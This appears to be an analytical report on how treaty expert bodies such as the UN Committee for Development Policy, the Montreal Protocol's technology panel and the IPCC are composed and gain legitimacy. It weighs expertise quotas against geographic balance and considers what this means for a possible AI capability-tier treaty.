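# Composition and Legitimacy of Expert Bodies That Make Technical Determinations Under Treaties

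## What expert bodies decide and why states accept or reject their findings

Many international agreements leave technical questions to expert bodies, which are panels, committees or author teams whose members are chosen for their knowledge and do not represent governments. Such bodies have advised governments on how soon industry could do without a chemical, how far the climate has warmed, and whether a country has grown too prosperous for special trade terms. Some of these answers are technical determinations, which are expert findings of fact or feasibility to which a treaty or an international body attaches consequences for states, such as changes in their obligations or in the help they receive.

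Whenever a treaty gives states different duties, someone has to decide which state belongs in which group, and decide again when circumstances change. Sometimes the drafters settle this in advance by writing a numerical threshold into the text. When the relevant facts change quickly or need interpretation, experts tend to decide.

An AI treaty with capability tiers would raise the same problem. It would group states by what their AI systems or computing power can do, and states in the same tier would have the same obligations. Those in the top tier might have to accept inspections of their largest data centres, while those in the lowest might have to do little more than file an annual report. No such treaty exists. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* describes the appointment of a 40-member scientific panel on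 AI in February 2026, but that panel writes yearly assessments and does not assign states to tiers.

### From finding to decision

The UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs) shows how an expert finding is one step in a sequence. The list names the poorest and most vulnerable states, and listing brings trade and aid benefits. Graduation means moving a state off the list, or from any category of obligations or benefits to another, and it can be expensive. LDC status gives exporters in Bangladesh duty-free access to 38 countries and trade blocs, and 73 per cent of the country's exports use LDC-specific preferences, according to *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*, a report in the Bangladeshi news outlet Ajker Patrika. Without the preferences, exporters faced the prospect of an average tariff of 12.5 per cent.

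An assessment sets out what experts know about a subject, such as how far the world has warmed, and does not itself change any state's legal position. A technical determination applies a standard to a case, as when the UN's Committee for Development Policy found Bangladesh above the graduation thresholds on all three least developed country (LDC) criteria (income per head, an index of human assets and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability). A recommendation proposes what a political body might adopt. In February 2026 Bangladesh asked the committee for three more years to prepare, and the committee's chair, José Antonio Ocampo, replied that it would be appropriate for the General Assembly to grant them, according to The Financial Express' *UN committee 'positive' on Bangladesh's request to defer LDC graduation*. The Assembly made the political decision at the end of October,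 moving the date from November 2026 to 24 November 2029. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) adds that Nepal received the same extension.

The committee found that Bangladesh was ready by a wide margin on the numbers, with a very low risk of falling back below the thresholds, but it still supported the delay. Its reasons included the crisis in the Middle East, unsettled energy supplies and changes in world trade. Ajker Patrika reports that the committee also thought Bangladesh's political transition merited consideration, although its framework does not recognise a domestic political transition as a reason for more time. None of these reasons comes from the three criteria. They are matters of judgement on which many people outside the committee would also claim a say, and a state that distrusts an expert body may be objecting to this part of its work,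 not to its calculations.

Political bodies can also depart from the advice. In 2024 the committee recommended that Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal graduate. The draft resolution submitted to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), *Report of the Committee for Development Policy on its twenty-sixth session* (2024), endorsed graduation for Cambodia and Senegal, took note of Djibouti's position and postponed its graduation "on an exceptional basis". A state that cannot dispute a finding may therefore still gain time. The committee has warned that the category loses credibility when countries stay on the list long after they have stopped resembling the rest of the group.

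Expert bodies differ in whether they set the criteria they apply. According to ECOSOC, the Committee for Development Policy both sets the criteria for least developed country (LDC) status and recommends which countries meet them. The states that wrote the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out substances harmful to the ozone layer, kept the job of setting criteria for themselves.

### Three bodies and what follows from their answers

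The Montreal Protocol uses a formula to determine which developing countries get more time to comply. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay compliance by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year of the first group of controlled substances when it joined or at any time up to 1 January 1999. These countries are called Article 5 parties, and the status still affects their deadlines. For hydrofluorocarbons, which the parties added to the treaty much later, the standard schedule for Article 5 parties begins with a freeze in 2024 and comes down to 20 per cent of the baseline from 2045, though the parties may allow some of them a slower schedule that begins in 2028. The article also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on money and technology from others. If an Article 5 party has taken every practicable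 step and still cannot comply because that help fell short, it may notify the Secretariat. Nobody may then start non-compliance procedures against it until the parties have met to consider the case.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol put technical and economic questions to its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, such as whether a substitute for a controlled substance is practical. They take expert assessments into account when they set the control schedules. The panel's terms of reference, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, bar it from recommending policy and from judging national plans. No panel decides which parties fall under Article 5.

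The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has a broader task. Its member governments commission reports on the state of climate science, and teams of authors write them from the published literature. Negotiators rely heavily on the reports, but no state moves from one class of duties to another because of them, so the IPCC produces assessments and hardly ever technical determinations in the strict sense. It is relevant here because its author teams have to cover a worldwide subject that researchers in rich countries dominate.

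The Committee for Development Policy does classify countries. It advises ECOSOC, reviews the list of least developed countries (LDCs) every three years and recommends which countries should join or leave. The Council takes a position, and the General Assembly makes the final decision. A country that graduates from the list starts to lose its LDC benefits after a preparatory period, which the committee put at five years for the countries it recommended for graduation in 2024. Of the three bodies, the committee comes closest to what a treaty with AI tiers would need.

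Members of such bodies normally serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they act as individuals and take no instructions from a government or employer. The Montreal panel's terms of reference apply this rule "irrespective of the source of their nominations", which is necessary because governments nominate the members. Even a state that believes members follow this rule can doubt a panel because of where they trained, which data they know best or who pays their salaries.

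### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A sound finding can still fail to persuade. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) suggested that efforts to put science to use work better when the people concerned find the information credible, salient and legitimate. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a 2002 working paper by Cash, Clark and much the same colleagues, defines these terms at greater length. Credibility is whether users believe a finding is technically sound. Salience is its relevance to a decision they face. Legitimacy is whether those affected accept that people entitled to reach the finding did so fairly.

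The working paper gives one example of an assessment that lacked relevance and one of a process whose legitimacy was questioned. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s, addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The founders of the IPCC focused mainly on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and participants from developing countries soon asked why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

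Cash and colleagues think each quality has a threshold, and that users disregard a finding that falls below it, however well the finding does on the other two. They also insist that the qualities depend on the user's perception. A state geological survey can send its best geologists to study an aquifer and have the results peer reviewed, and local landowners may still conclude that the geologists do not understand conditions on their land.

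Few users can check an expert finding for themselves, so they judge it by how the scientists worked, which organisations stood behind them and who took part. This is perhaps the paper's most useful point for anyone composing a panel, because outsiders use the membership list to judge competence as well as fairness. A ministry with no AI specialists has little reason to consider a panel competent or fair if it recognises none of the people or institutions on it.

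The framework is widely used, but the evidence for it is limited. The 2002 paper draws on a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of cases: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. None of the cases concerns a treaty panel that classifies states, and the paper offers its institutional remedies as hypotheses. Other researchers have since applied the framework to expert committees. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, uses it with the criteria named quality, relevance and legitimacy. The framework is a useful list of ways a panel can fail, but it does not show how to allocate seats.

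Political scientists often divide the sources of legitimacy into input, throughput and output. Input legitimacy can come from participation, when a state accepts a finding because people from its region, or with its concerns, had a hand in it. Throughput legitimacy can come from fair procedure, such as published rules, reasons for each finding and a way to object. Both participation and procedure came up when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel. Iran's representative wanted the voice of developing countries heard, and the United Kingdom's wanted the members to publish their working procedures. Output legitimacy can come from good results. A state may come to trust a body it had no part in because the body's findings have held up or the arrangement has served the state well.

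Cash and colleagues define legitimacy by participation and procedure only. They treat a good record as a matter of credibility, which grows as users look back and judge whether the scientists were right. Whether a record counts toward legitimacy or credibility, a new panel has none and must rely on participation and procedure for some years. A state's apparent satisfaction with a result may not show that it considers the panel legitimate. Bangladesh's government welcomed the committee's assessment in 2026, but the assessment matched what it had asked for. Acceptance of a finding that went against a state's interests would be far better evidence.

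### When one quality costs another

A rule that protects credibility can damage legitimacy, as happened in crop breeding. Breeders at the international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, and in similar programmes, long worked without farmers. They feared that involving farmers would make it impossible to standardise field trials, and that other scientists would then doubt the results. The research kept its scientific standing, but the crops did not suit local soils or ways of farming and lacked the taste and storage qualities that growers wanted. Farmers also saw the process as illegitimate because no one had consulted them. Cash and colleagues describe later attempts to involve farmers while keeping controlled trials, though they had no results to report yet.

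The Montreal panel admits no observers to its meetings and restricts access to its drafts. These rules probably make it harder for companies and governments to pressure members during discussion. They also mean that a state with no national present must trust a discussion it cannot observe.

The two qualities do not always conflict, and the disagreement about geographic balance (a rule or aim about how members are spread across regions or groups of countries) is largely about how often they do. Cash and colleagues argue that adding developing-country scientists to an assessment dominated by the North can bring in knowledge it lacked and so improve all three qualities together, whereas the usual worry is that each seat given for balance is a seat lost to expertise. Their best support is the fisheries case. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the official stock assessments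 used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen complained mainly that the process was unfair, but they also had evidence against the claim that the stock was healthy. So whether inclusion makes a panel less accurate depends on whether people outside it know something its members do not.

### The design problem

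When a field's leading specialists are concentrated in a few countries, the most expert panel and the most representative panel have different members. Suppose a panel has 20 seats, and 16 of the world's 20 strongest specialists work in two countries. If states want half the seats to go to the rest of the world, they must replace six of the 16 with lower-ranked specialists from other countries. The loss of expertise may be trivial if the replacements are nearly as good as the people they replace, and serious if they are much weaker. It also depends on what the seats are for, since a single ranking assumes that all 20 members need the same skill.

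Choosing experts for skill alone also does not guarantee that anyone will use their findings. In the El Niño case, an institute at Columbia University in New York, with US government funding, had the forecasting capacity and tried to serve southern Africa. It struggled there as a foreign body, and research that Cash and colleagues cite concluded that it needed closer links with local institutions, which could give the forecasts more legitimacy. A similar forecasting centre in the US-affiliated Pacific islands did better by building local managers' data and questions into its forecasts from the start.

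Expertise in AI capability is extremely concentrated. The companies and laboratories that train the most capable models are currently mainly in the United States and China, and much of the knowledge needed to measure a model is held by the company that built it. A panel of the leading specialists would therefore draw heavily on people from these two states, which have the most at stake in where the top tier begins. Other states would have to accept the panel's judgment of which tier they belong in and which tier the United States and China belong in.

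## Filling seats by quota and by missing skills: the Montreal Protocol's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) tries to secure both expertise and representation through two requests to governments. About half its members should come from developing countries (the Article 5 parties), and candidates should have skills that the panel has publicly listed as missing. The parties (the treaty's member states) were already trying to recruit more experts from Article 5 parties in 1995. They adopted the present rules in 2012 as new terms of reference in Decision XXIV/8.

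### From nomination to report

Most members reach the panel by leading one of its five technical options committees, which cover fire suppression; foams; methyl bromide (a fumigant); medical and chemical uses; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Under the terms of reference published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the panel should have 18 to 22 members: two or three chairs, the two co-chairs of each committee, and two to four senior experts with knowledge that the co-chairs lack. Each committee should have about 20 members. Both the panel and the committees have an overall goal of "about 50 per cent" of members from Article 5 parties, with no penalty for missing it.

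Governments control entry to the panel. A party nominates a member through its national focal point, the office that handles the protocol's business. Nobody who represents a party may serve. The panel's co-chairs may also find a candidate, but the candidate's national focal point has to agree. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of all member states, then appoints members for up to four years and can reappoint them, with no limit on the number of terms.

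Sitting experts had more say over appointments before 2012. Under the earlier rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments submitted nominations to the panel for consideration, and the panel only had to consult a government about candidates it chose itself. The rules also provided for four to six senior experts, whom the parties could choose for "specific expertise or geographical balance". Since 2012 senior experts have had to be chosen for specific expertise, with geography and gender taken into account.

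The experts have more control over appointments to the bodies below TEAP. Committee co-chairs appoint their committees' members in consultation with TEAP, though they must involve the national focal point before a nomination goes ahead. TEAP also sets up temporary task forces for questions that take about a year, and it appoints their members. The 50 per cent goal does not cover task forces, but the terms of reference require a balance of expertise and a published account of how TEAP chose the members.

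Members serve in a personal capacity, and a government cannot recall one in mid-term. TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, and the member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties. But reappointment requires a new nomination, so a government that dislikes a member's work can end that member's service within four years by not renominating them. This renewal rule is probably the weakest point in the protection of members' independence.

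The panel and its committees meet and write only in English. They work by consensus, and their reports must reflect minority views. TEAP reviews a committee's reports and may attach comments, but it can make only editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. Because TEAP may not recommend policy, its reports use the stock phrase "parties may wish to consider" before a possible course of action.

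It can be hard to distinguish describing an option from arguing for it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 TEAP told delegates that broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, could affect the supply of substitutes for controlled substances. TEAP wanted regulators in different jurisdictions to align their approaches more closely. When the European Union, which was preparing its own PFAS proposal, asked about this, TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral" and was not targeting any one country.

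### The list of missing skills

TEAP must publish, at least once a year, a matrix of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs, covering geographic balance as well as knowledge. Governments are meant to read the matrix before nominating anyone. In 2018, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/16* urged them to consult both the matrix and the panel's co-chairs before making nominations, which suggests that some had been nominating people for other reasons.

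Some entries in the May version of the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) are open to candidates from anywhere, while others specify both a skill and the place a candidate should come from.

| Committee | Missing skill | Where candidates should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fire suppression | Halons (fire-extinguishing gases) in merchant shipping, and their recovery from shipbreaking | Pakistan |
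| Fire suppression | Use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and their alternatives | Central or South America, the Middle East, southern Africa |
| Foams | Production of extruded polystyrene | India and China |
| Foams | Technical work in firms that prepare polyurethane systems | Southern Africa, South Korea, the Middle East and Latin America in particular, with a preference for smaller firms |
| Medical and chemical uses | Manufacture of aerosols and inhalers | Africa, China and South America, and non-Article 5 parties |
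| Medical and chemical uses | Manufacture of semiconductors and other electronics | East Asia, non-Article 5 parties |
| Methyl bromide | Alternatives for treating quarantine pests in traded farm goods | Any party |

The Pakistani entry is the clearest example of the two criteria supporting each other. Old ships carry halons in their fire-fighting systems, and the committee wants someone who knows what happens to the gas when a yard takes a ship apart. Such a person is most likely to work where the yards are, so one appointment gives the committee both the skill and an Article 5 member. The inshore fishermen in Cash and colleagues' cod case would have been useful for the same reason.

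The sitting experts write this list, though. TEAP identifies the gaps after considering which members' terms are about to end, and a panel is not well placed to notice what none of its members knows. In May 2026 TEAP listed no needs for the refrigeration committee or the group of senior experts, and all its requests for people from southern Africa were for committee seats.

### Counting the 2026 panel

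The slides of TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), which its co-chairs presented in Bangkok in July, list 21 members with a country beside each name. Ten come from Article 5 parties: three from Brazil, two from China and one each from Colombia, Costa Rica, Egypt, India and Lebanon. Eleven come from other parties: four from the United States, three from the United Kingdom, two from Australia and one each from Italy and Japan. The slides do not mark which members come from Article 5 parties, so this division is based on each country's status under the treaty. They also do not indicate whether the country listed is that of the member's passport, employer or nominating government. The 2018 decision lists the same countries for the five people it appointed who still serve.

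Members from Article 5 parties hold 10 of the panel's 21 seats, or 48 per cent, which meets its goal, but they are not spread evenly over the kinds of seat. Fifteen members chair the panel or one of its committees, and only five of them are from Article 5 parties. The other six are senior experts, five of whom are from Article 5 parties. The 2012 terms of reference allow at most four senior experts, so the panel has come close to parity by exceeding its own limit on members who do not chair a committee.

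Who co-chairs a committee matters because the co-chairs appoint its members and lead the drafting of its reports. The fire suppression committee has a British and an American co-chair and has asked for one from an Article 5 party. The other four committees each have at least one already, including two of the four co-chairs on the refrigeration committee and one of the three on the medical and chemicals committee.

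The quota also does not show which developing countries fill the seats. Brazil, China and India together hold six of the ten. Africa has one member, an Egyptian, and sub-Saharan Africa has none. None of the ten comes from a least developed country or a small island state, although such countries face many of the same duties with far smaller ministries. An Algerian senior expert was on the panel in 2018, but the parties renewed him for only one year and he is no longer listed.

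The parties balance TEAP's membership only between Article 5 parties and the rest, though they already use a finer rule, by region, for bodies where governments sit. The executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, which helps Article 5 parties pay for compliance, has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from the rest. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each hold two of the seven Article 5 seats, and the last seat rotates. If TEAP's ten Article 5 members followed the same proportions, leaving the rotating seat aside, Africa would have about three members instead of one, and Latin America and the Caribbean about three instead of five.

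Slow turnover makes the imbalance harder to correct. The terms of reference call for both continuity and "reasonable turnover", but all six of the parties' appointments in 2018 were for additional terms, and five of those six people still had seats eight years later. In July 2026 TEAP asked governments to help it improve its balance of gender, geography and age.

### How findings have fared

Some findings go through with little argument. Canada submitted a patented process called Steam Plasma Arc for destroying controlled substances. A party may take account of destroyed amounts in its reported production only if the parties have approved the technology used. The medical and chemicals committee found that the process belonged in a category of its own and suggested that the parties might wish to approve it for three groups of concentrated substances. The data covered fewer substances than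 the data for technologies already approved. The July meeting forwarded a draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties. The determination was strictly technical and affected no state's vital interests.

Methyl bromide was more contentious. Farmers used the gas to kill pests in soil, and the treaty ended ordinary use in 2005 for non-Article 5 parties and in 2015 for Article 5 parties. A party could request an exemption for a critical use, one for which growers had no feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee examined each request, and the parties then decided how many tonnes to allow. If the committee found that an alternative worked, growers could lose a product they relied on. In the first round, the parties could not agree at their 2003 annual meeting, where the size of the United States' request was a main point of dispute. They had to call an extraordinary meeting in Montreal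 in March 2004 to settle the exemptions for 2005.

The exemptions eventually ended. TEAP received the last critical-use nomination in 2025 and none in 2026, and it puts the total phased out over 30 years at 62,000 tonnes. This suggests that the procedure worked, though slowly. It does not show how much of the decline came from the committee's findings and how much from growers changing their methods for other reasons.

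The committee has had much less effect on methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, which the treaty exempts altogether. Global production for these uses was 8,935 tonnes in 2024. The committee finds that nearly all pre-shipment uses, about 3,000 tonnes a year, have effective and safer alternatives, and it has invited the parties to consider narrowing the exemption. Only the parties can do this, and until they do, the finding does not restrict use. India and the United States account for over 40 per cent of quarantine and pre-shipment use. Emissions continue unabated, and atmospheric concentrations of the gas have stopped falling.

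The 2026 dispute was about money. The parties refill the Multilateral Fund every three years, and they asked TEAP to estimate its needs for 2027 to 2029. In May a task force estimated 1.282 to 1.755 billion dollars. Most of this was for phasing down HFCs (702 million to 1.053 billion) and phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an older generation of refrigerants (451 to 573 million). The remaining 129 million, for institutional strengthening and standard activities, was the same in every scenario. Much of the spread came from assumptions about timing and unit cost. The high figures are based on the fund paying for HFC projects early, and the low ones on it paying gradually.

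In Bangkok the donors said the estimate was too high. The United States complained that the task force was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Canada, Japan and the EU joined it in asking for figures based on what countries actually consume, and Australia and New Zealand pointed to money left over from the previous round. Actual consumption can differ greatly from the treaty's limits. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes, must come down to 90 and already consumes only 80. An estimate that starts from the baseline includes the cost of a ten-tonne cut, which an estimate based on consumption would leave out.

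TEAP answered that its instructions told it to start from the baseline. The parties had written those instructions in November 2025, after an argument about the same question. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, an account of that meeting by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that the United States repeatedly called the last replenishment too high and expected the fund's executive committee to approve little more than half of the money. The United States had thus taken its position before the task force produced a figure. Some of the donors' technical objections succeeded, though. When questioned by Japan, TEAP accepted that it had been optimistic to assume that all 19 Article 5 parties still outside the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement on HFCs, would ratify it.

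Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon defended the estimate and said the replenishment should match the needs TEAP had identified. Other Article 5 parties thought it was incomplete. Cuba, the Cook Islands and Samoa spoke for countries that use little refrigerant but still have to pay for training, licensing and customs controls. TEAP confirmed that its figures for these countries covered little beyond fixed and training costs, and that it had no method for costing digital tools. It had written a chapter on the special needs of low-volume countries, but did not use the information on digital tools and on managing refrigerants over their life cycle in its totals. Cuba proposed passing the chapter's conclusions to the fund's executive committee, but the EU, Canada and the United States objected, and the meeting took no action.

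A smaller group of delegates spent most of the week agreeing on the task force's next steps, and asked it to use data on past costs and test other assumptions. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* gives the revised range as 1.230 to 1.692 billion dollars, including support costs, only about 4 per cent lower at either end. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency, and reports that the group itself recommended a sum close to the previous round's 965 million dollars.

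In November 2026 the parties agreed in Kigali on 695 million dollars (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), which is 57 per cent of the low end of the revised range. Of this, 360 million dollars is new money and 335 million is carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The large carry-over gives the donors' complaint some support, although money can also go unspent because projects were slow to win approval. Article 5 parties that later miss their targets could cite the panel's estimate as evidence that the promised help fell short.

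On this evidence, seats on the panel did little to persuade governments to accept the estimate. The United States has more members on the panel than any other party and was the estimate's sharpest critic. The objections that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records were about assumptions and method, and each side's view of the method depended largely on whether it would pay or receive money.

### Who redesigns the panel

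The parties have also asked for years whether the panel has the right structure. In the 2012 decision they requested advice on the future shape of the committees, and a year later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/6*, they asked for a proposed configuration. In 2023 they again asked for options for organising the panel's work. At the end of 2025 they postponed a decision and asked for more detail.

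TEAP's 2026 reply mostly reported what each committee preferred for itself. The foams and methyl bromide committees wanted to stay as they were. The fire suppression committee wanted to keep its structure but add members and an Article 5 co-chair. The refrigeration committee, with about 40 members and four co-chairs, called its arrangement very effective. The medical and chemicals committee, also with about 40 members, asked for a fourth co-chair and formal recognition of the two subcommittees through which it already works. When the United States raised the point, TEAP admitted that asking committees whether they should be restructured might produce biased answers. Allafrica's account of the Kigali meeting mentions no decision on restructuring.

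### What speaks for and against the arrangement

A skills list makes a quota harder to abuse. A government that must fill half a panel from its own part of the world may be tempted to nominate a loyal official or a friend, but if the list is published, other governments can ask what the nominee knows about foams or fumigants. The quota also gives the experts a reason to look beyond the people they already meet at conferences. This approach suits refrigeration because every country has technicians who service the equipment, and some problems, such as how a system performs in extreme heat, arise mainly outside rich countries. It would work less well in a field where a few firms hold nearly all the practical knowledge.

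The arrangement also has drawbacks that are not apparent from the 50 per cent figure. A member from China and a member from Lesotho count equally toward it. National focal points nominate candidates, and a ministry with one official for ozone matters will find fewer than Brazil's. The English-only rule excludes more people, particularly those who gained their expertise in a workshop or shipyard and have never had to write reports in English.

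Membership also depends on who can afford to serve. More than 150 experts work on the panel and its committees as volunteers. TEAP reports that it is losing key members because they retire or lose support for their participation. It also reports that many experts from non-Article 5 parties have no funding for travel and subsistence, because some governments that nominate experts do not pay their costs. TEAP wants travel support to be available to members from any country. The Ozone Secretariat has supported some experts from non-Article 5 parties, but in July TEAP could not tell Barbados how many needed support.

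Paying for flights would solve only part of the problem, because members receive no fee for their weeks of work. Employees of large firms and public agencies can often serve on their employer's time, and retired people can serve on their own. A refrigeration engineer with a small business in Maputo loses income for every day spent on a report, yet the foams committee hopes to attract people like this when it asks for experts from smaller firms in southern Africa. Some members depend on employers with a stake in the findings, so the panel requires them to disclose who funds their participation. More online meetings would save money, but TEAP warns that consensus depends on trust, which is hard to build without meeting in person, especially for new members. The Secretariat has little to spare for travel or fees, and the trust fund that pays for the protocol's operations is on course to fall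 below its required reserve by 2031.

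## Selecting authors from thousands of nominees: the climate panel

The IPCC chose 664 of 3,771 nominees to write and edit its Seventh Assessment Report. It has no quota like the Montreal panel's 50 per cent. Governments elect the scientists who choose the authors. Governments also approve the summary of each finished report line by line.

### From nominee to author

The procedure for selecting authors is in Appendix A to the principles governing the panel's work, which the IPCC (2013) amended. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers can nominate authors. Observer organisations are bodies that the panel admits to its sessions, such as universities, research institutes and campaign groups.

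In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) explains that scientists usually put themselves or a colleague forward to their government's focal point, often in the environment ministry or the weather service. The focal point assesses the applications and sends some of them to the IPCC.

The elected officers form the Bureau, which has a section for each of the panel's three working groups. The first group covers the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts and how societies can adapt, and the third mitigation, or limiting emissions. Each section picks the authors for its group's report and can include people nobody nominated if it knows their published work. For the Seventh Assessment, the Secretary of the IPCC (2025) invited nominations in March 2025, and the three sections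 presented their choices in Geneva on 2 July.

Appendix A tells those selecting authors to aim for a range of scientific views and expertise, geographical representation, gender balance, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before. Only the geographical aim includes a number, "at least one and normally two or more" authors from developing countries. This is a low minimum, since a chapter team of 15 could meet it with two. Chapters about a particular region should have authors from that region, though outsiders may join when their contribution is essential. Each section has to report to the governments on how far it achieved these aims.

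The 664 people are coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters; lead authors, who draft the sections; and review editors, who check that chapter teams deal properly with comments. Chapter teams can also enlist contributing authors, who need no nomination and do not appear in the official figures. The working group co-chairs now advise teams on how to choose contributors to correct existing imbalances.

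Under the Montreal Protocol, a candidate's government has to agree to the nomination. For the IPCC, observer organisations and officers of the panel can also nominate authors, so a government cannot keep its country's scientists off the list by nominating only loyal officials or nobody at all.

### Passports and workplaces

The IPCC (2025) announced that the 664 people selected came from 111 countries, and that 51 per cent were from developing countries and countries with economies in transition (those that moved from central planning to a market economy). For the Sixth Assessment it had appointed 721 people from over 90 countries, 44 per cent of them from these two groups. The share of women rose from 33 to 46 per cent between the two assessments.

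The teams shrank from 721 authors to 664 between the two reports, so the rise from 44 to 51 per cent meant only about 22 more people, from about 317 to about 339. Over the same period the number of authors from developed countries fell by nearly 80, which accounts for most of the improvement in balance.

Tandon found that 280 authors of the Seventh Assessment, or 42 per cent, work at institutions in the global south, a record for an IPCC assessment report. Half of the authors, or about 332, are citizens of countries in the global south. The difference implies that at least 52 or so southern citizens work in the north. The number could be higher, because northern citizens who work in the south, such as a German at an institute in Nairobi, partly offset them in the totals.

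Some national totals change considerably depending on whether authors are counted by workplace or by citizenship. The United Kingdom has the most authors by workplace, 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other states, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship, nine work elsewhere, including in Nepal, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. An Indian citizen who works in Nepal counts toward the global south either way, but toward India only by citizenship. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and only five of the 13 are Saudi citizens.

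The IPCC and Carbon Brief also divide the world differently. Carbon Brief puts Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand in the global north and all other countries in the south. The IPCC's 51 per cent includes authors from economies in transition, so it covers a Ukrainian working in Kyiv, whom Carbon Brief would place in the north. The IPCC's announcement does not specify whether an author "comes from" their country of citizenship or the country where they work. The IPCC probably used citizenship, because its 51 per cent is close to Carbon Brief's result by citizenship. The number of countries fits this reading, since Carbon Brief found authors working in 90 countries and the IPCC counted 111.

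Comparisons between assessments can mislead when the figures come from different sources. The IPCC's own figures show the developing-country share of authors rising seven points, from 44 per cent in the Sixth Assessment to 51 per cent in the next. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*, an article in a climate newsletter, puts the Sixth Assessment share at 35 per cent and does not explain its method. Comparing that figure with the IPCC's 51 per cent would give a rise of 16 points.

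Counting authors by citizenship shows whether people from a region took part at all, and a government looking for its nationals on the list will probably use that count. Counting by workplace shows which institutions gain experience of the process and which employers support it with staff time. It also better indicates who works every day with local data and ministries. Only the workplace count covers the IPCC's whole history, because earlier reports do not list citizenship. IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution, and a count by citizenship alone would hide that obstacle.

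More than 200 authors work in Europe, around 80 in South America and around 70 in Africa. The University of Cape Town alone employs ten, about one in seven of the African total. The share of authors from institutions in the global South is highest in the working group on impacts and adaptation and lowest in the one on physical science.

### Who leads and who is heard

Authors selected for a chapter team do not necessarily have influence over the chapter. Researchers have studied who is selected, how authors are connected to each other, and what they report about their experience.

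Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted the panel's authors by country over its first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Close to half of all countries had never had an author, and none of these belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Countries had more authors if they were richer or more populous, had more university graduates or used English, and the panel cannot change any of these factors by inviting more nominations.

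*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traces where contributors to the Fifth Assessment's volume on mitigation had studied and worked, and which of them had published together. Institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom were the main training sites, including for authors from other countries. A small number of authors wrote together regularly, and economists, engineers and natural scientists held the central positions in the co-authorship network. On this evidence, Corbera and colleagues doubted that wider geographical participation would broaden the range of views as much as its supporters expected. Place of training is in effect a third way to count authors, and the IPCC's published lists do not include it.

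People who trained at the same university can still disagree, particularly about what their own countries need. A Brazilian economist with a British doctorate may know a great deal about land use in Brazil that no colleague in London does. The study shows shared careers and publications, but it does not show that the chapter would have reached different conclusions with other authors.

For *Climate for women in climate science*, Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) gathered responses from more than 100 women who had written for the IPCC. Some described good experiences, while others felt poorly represented and heard. The women also reported obstacles related to nationality, race, command of English and academic discipline. Because the responses came only from women, the study cannot show how far men from the same countries faced the same obstacles.

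Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, distinguished three reasons for wanting a diverse team. Diversity may make a report easier for governments to accept, or it may improve the content. The most demanding reason is that it may change how experts and societies produce knowledge together. Counting members' nationalities serves the first reason reasonably well, but for the other two it matters what members do once they have joined.

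Some of the IPCC's own officers share this concern. Joy Jacqueline Pereira, a co-chair of the mitigation group, told governments in Lima in October 2025 that long gaps between meetings could harm inclusion. Authors who see each other often at other scientific events may keep working informally without the rest of the chapter team. In this way, the co-author networks that Corbera and colleagues mapped could give their members influence over a text. The IPCC's draft record of the session (2026) lists remedies already under way, including orientation sessions in several time zones, early-career scientists from developing countries to help run chapters, and negotiations with publishers for free access to journals. Delegates still complained that developing-country authors lacked the support to contribute effectively throughout the cycle.

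### Line-by-line approval

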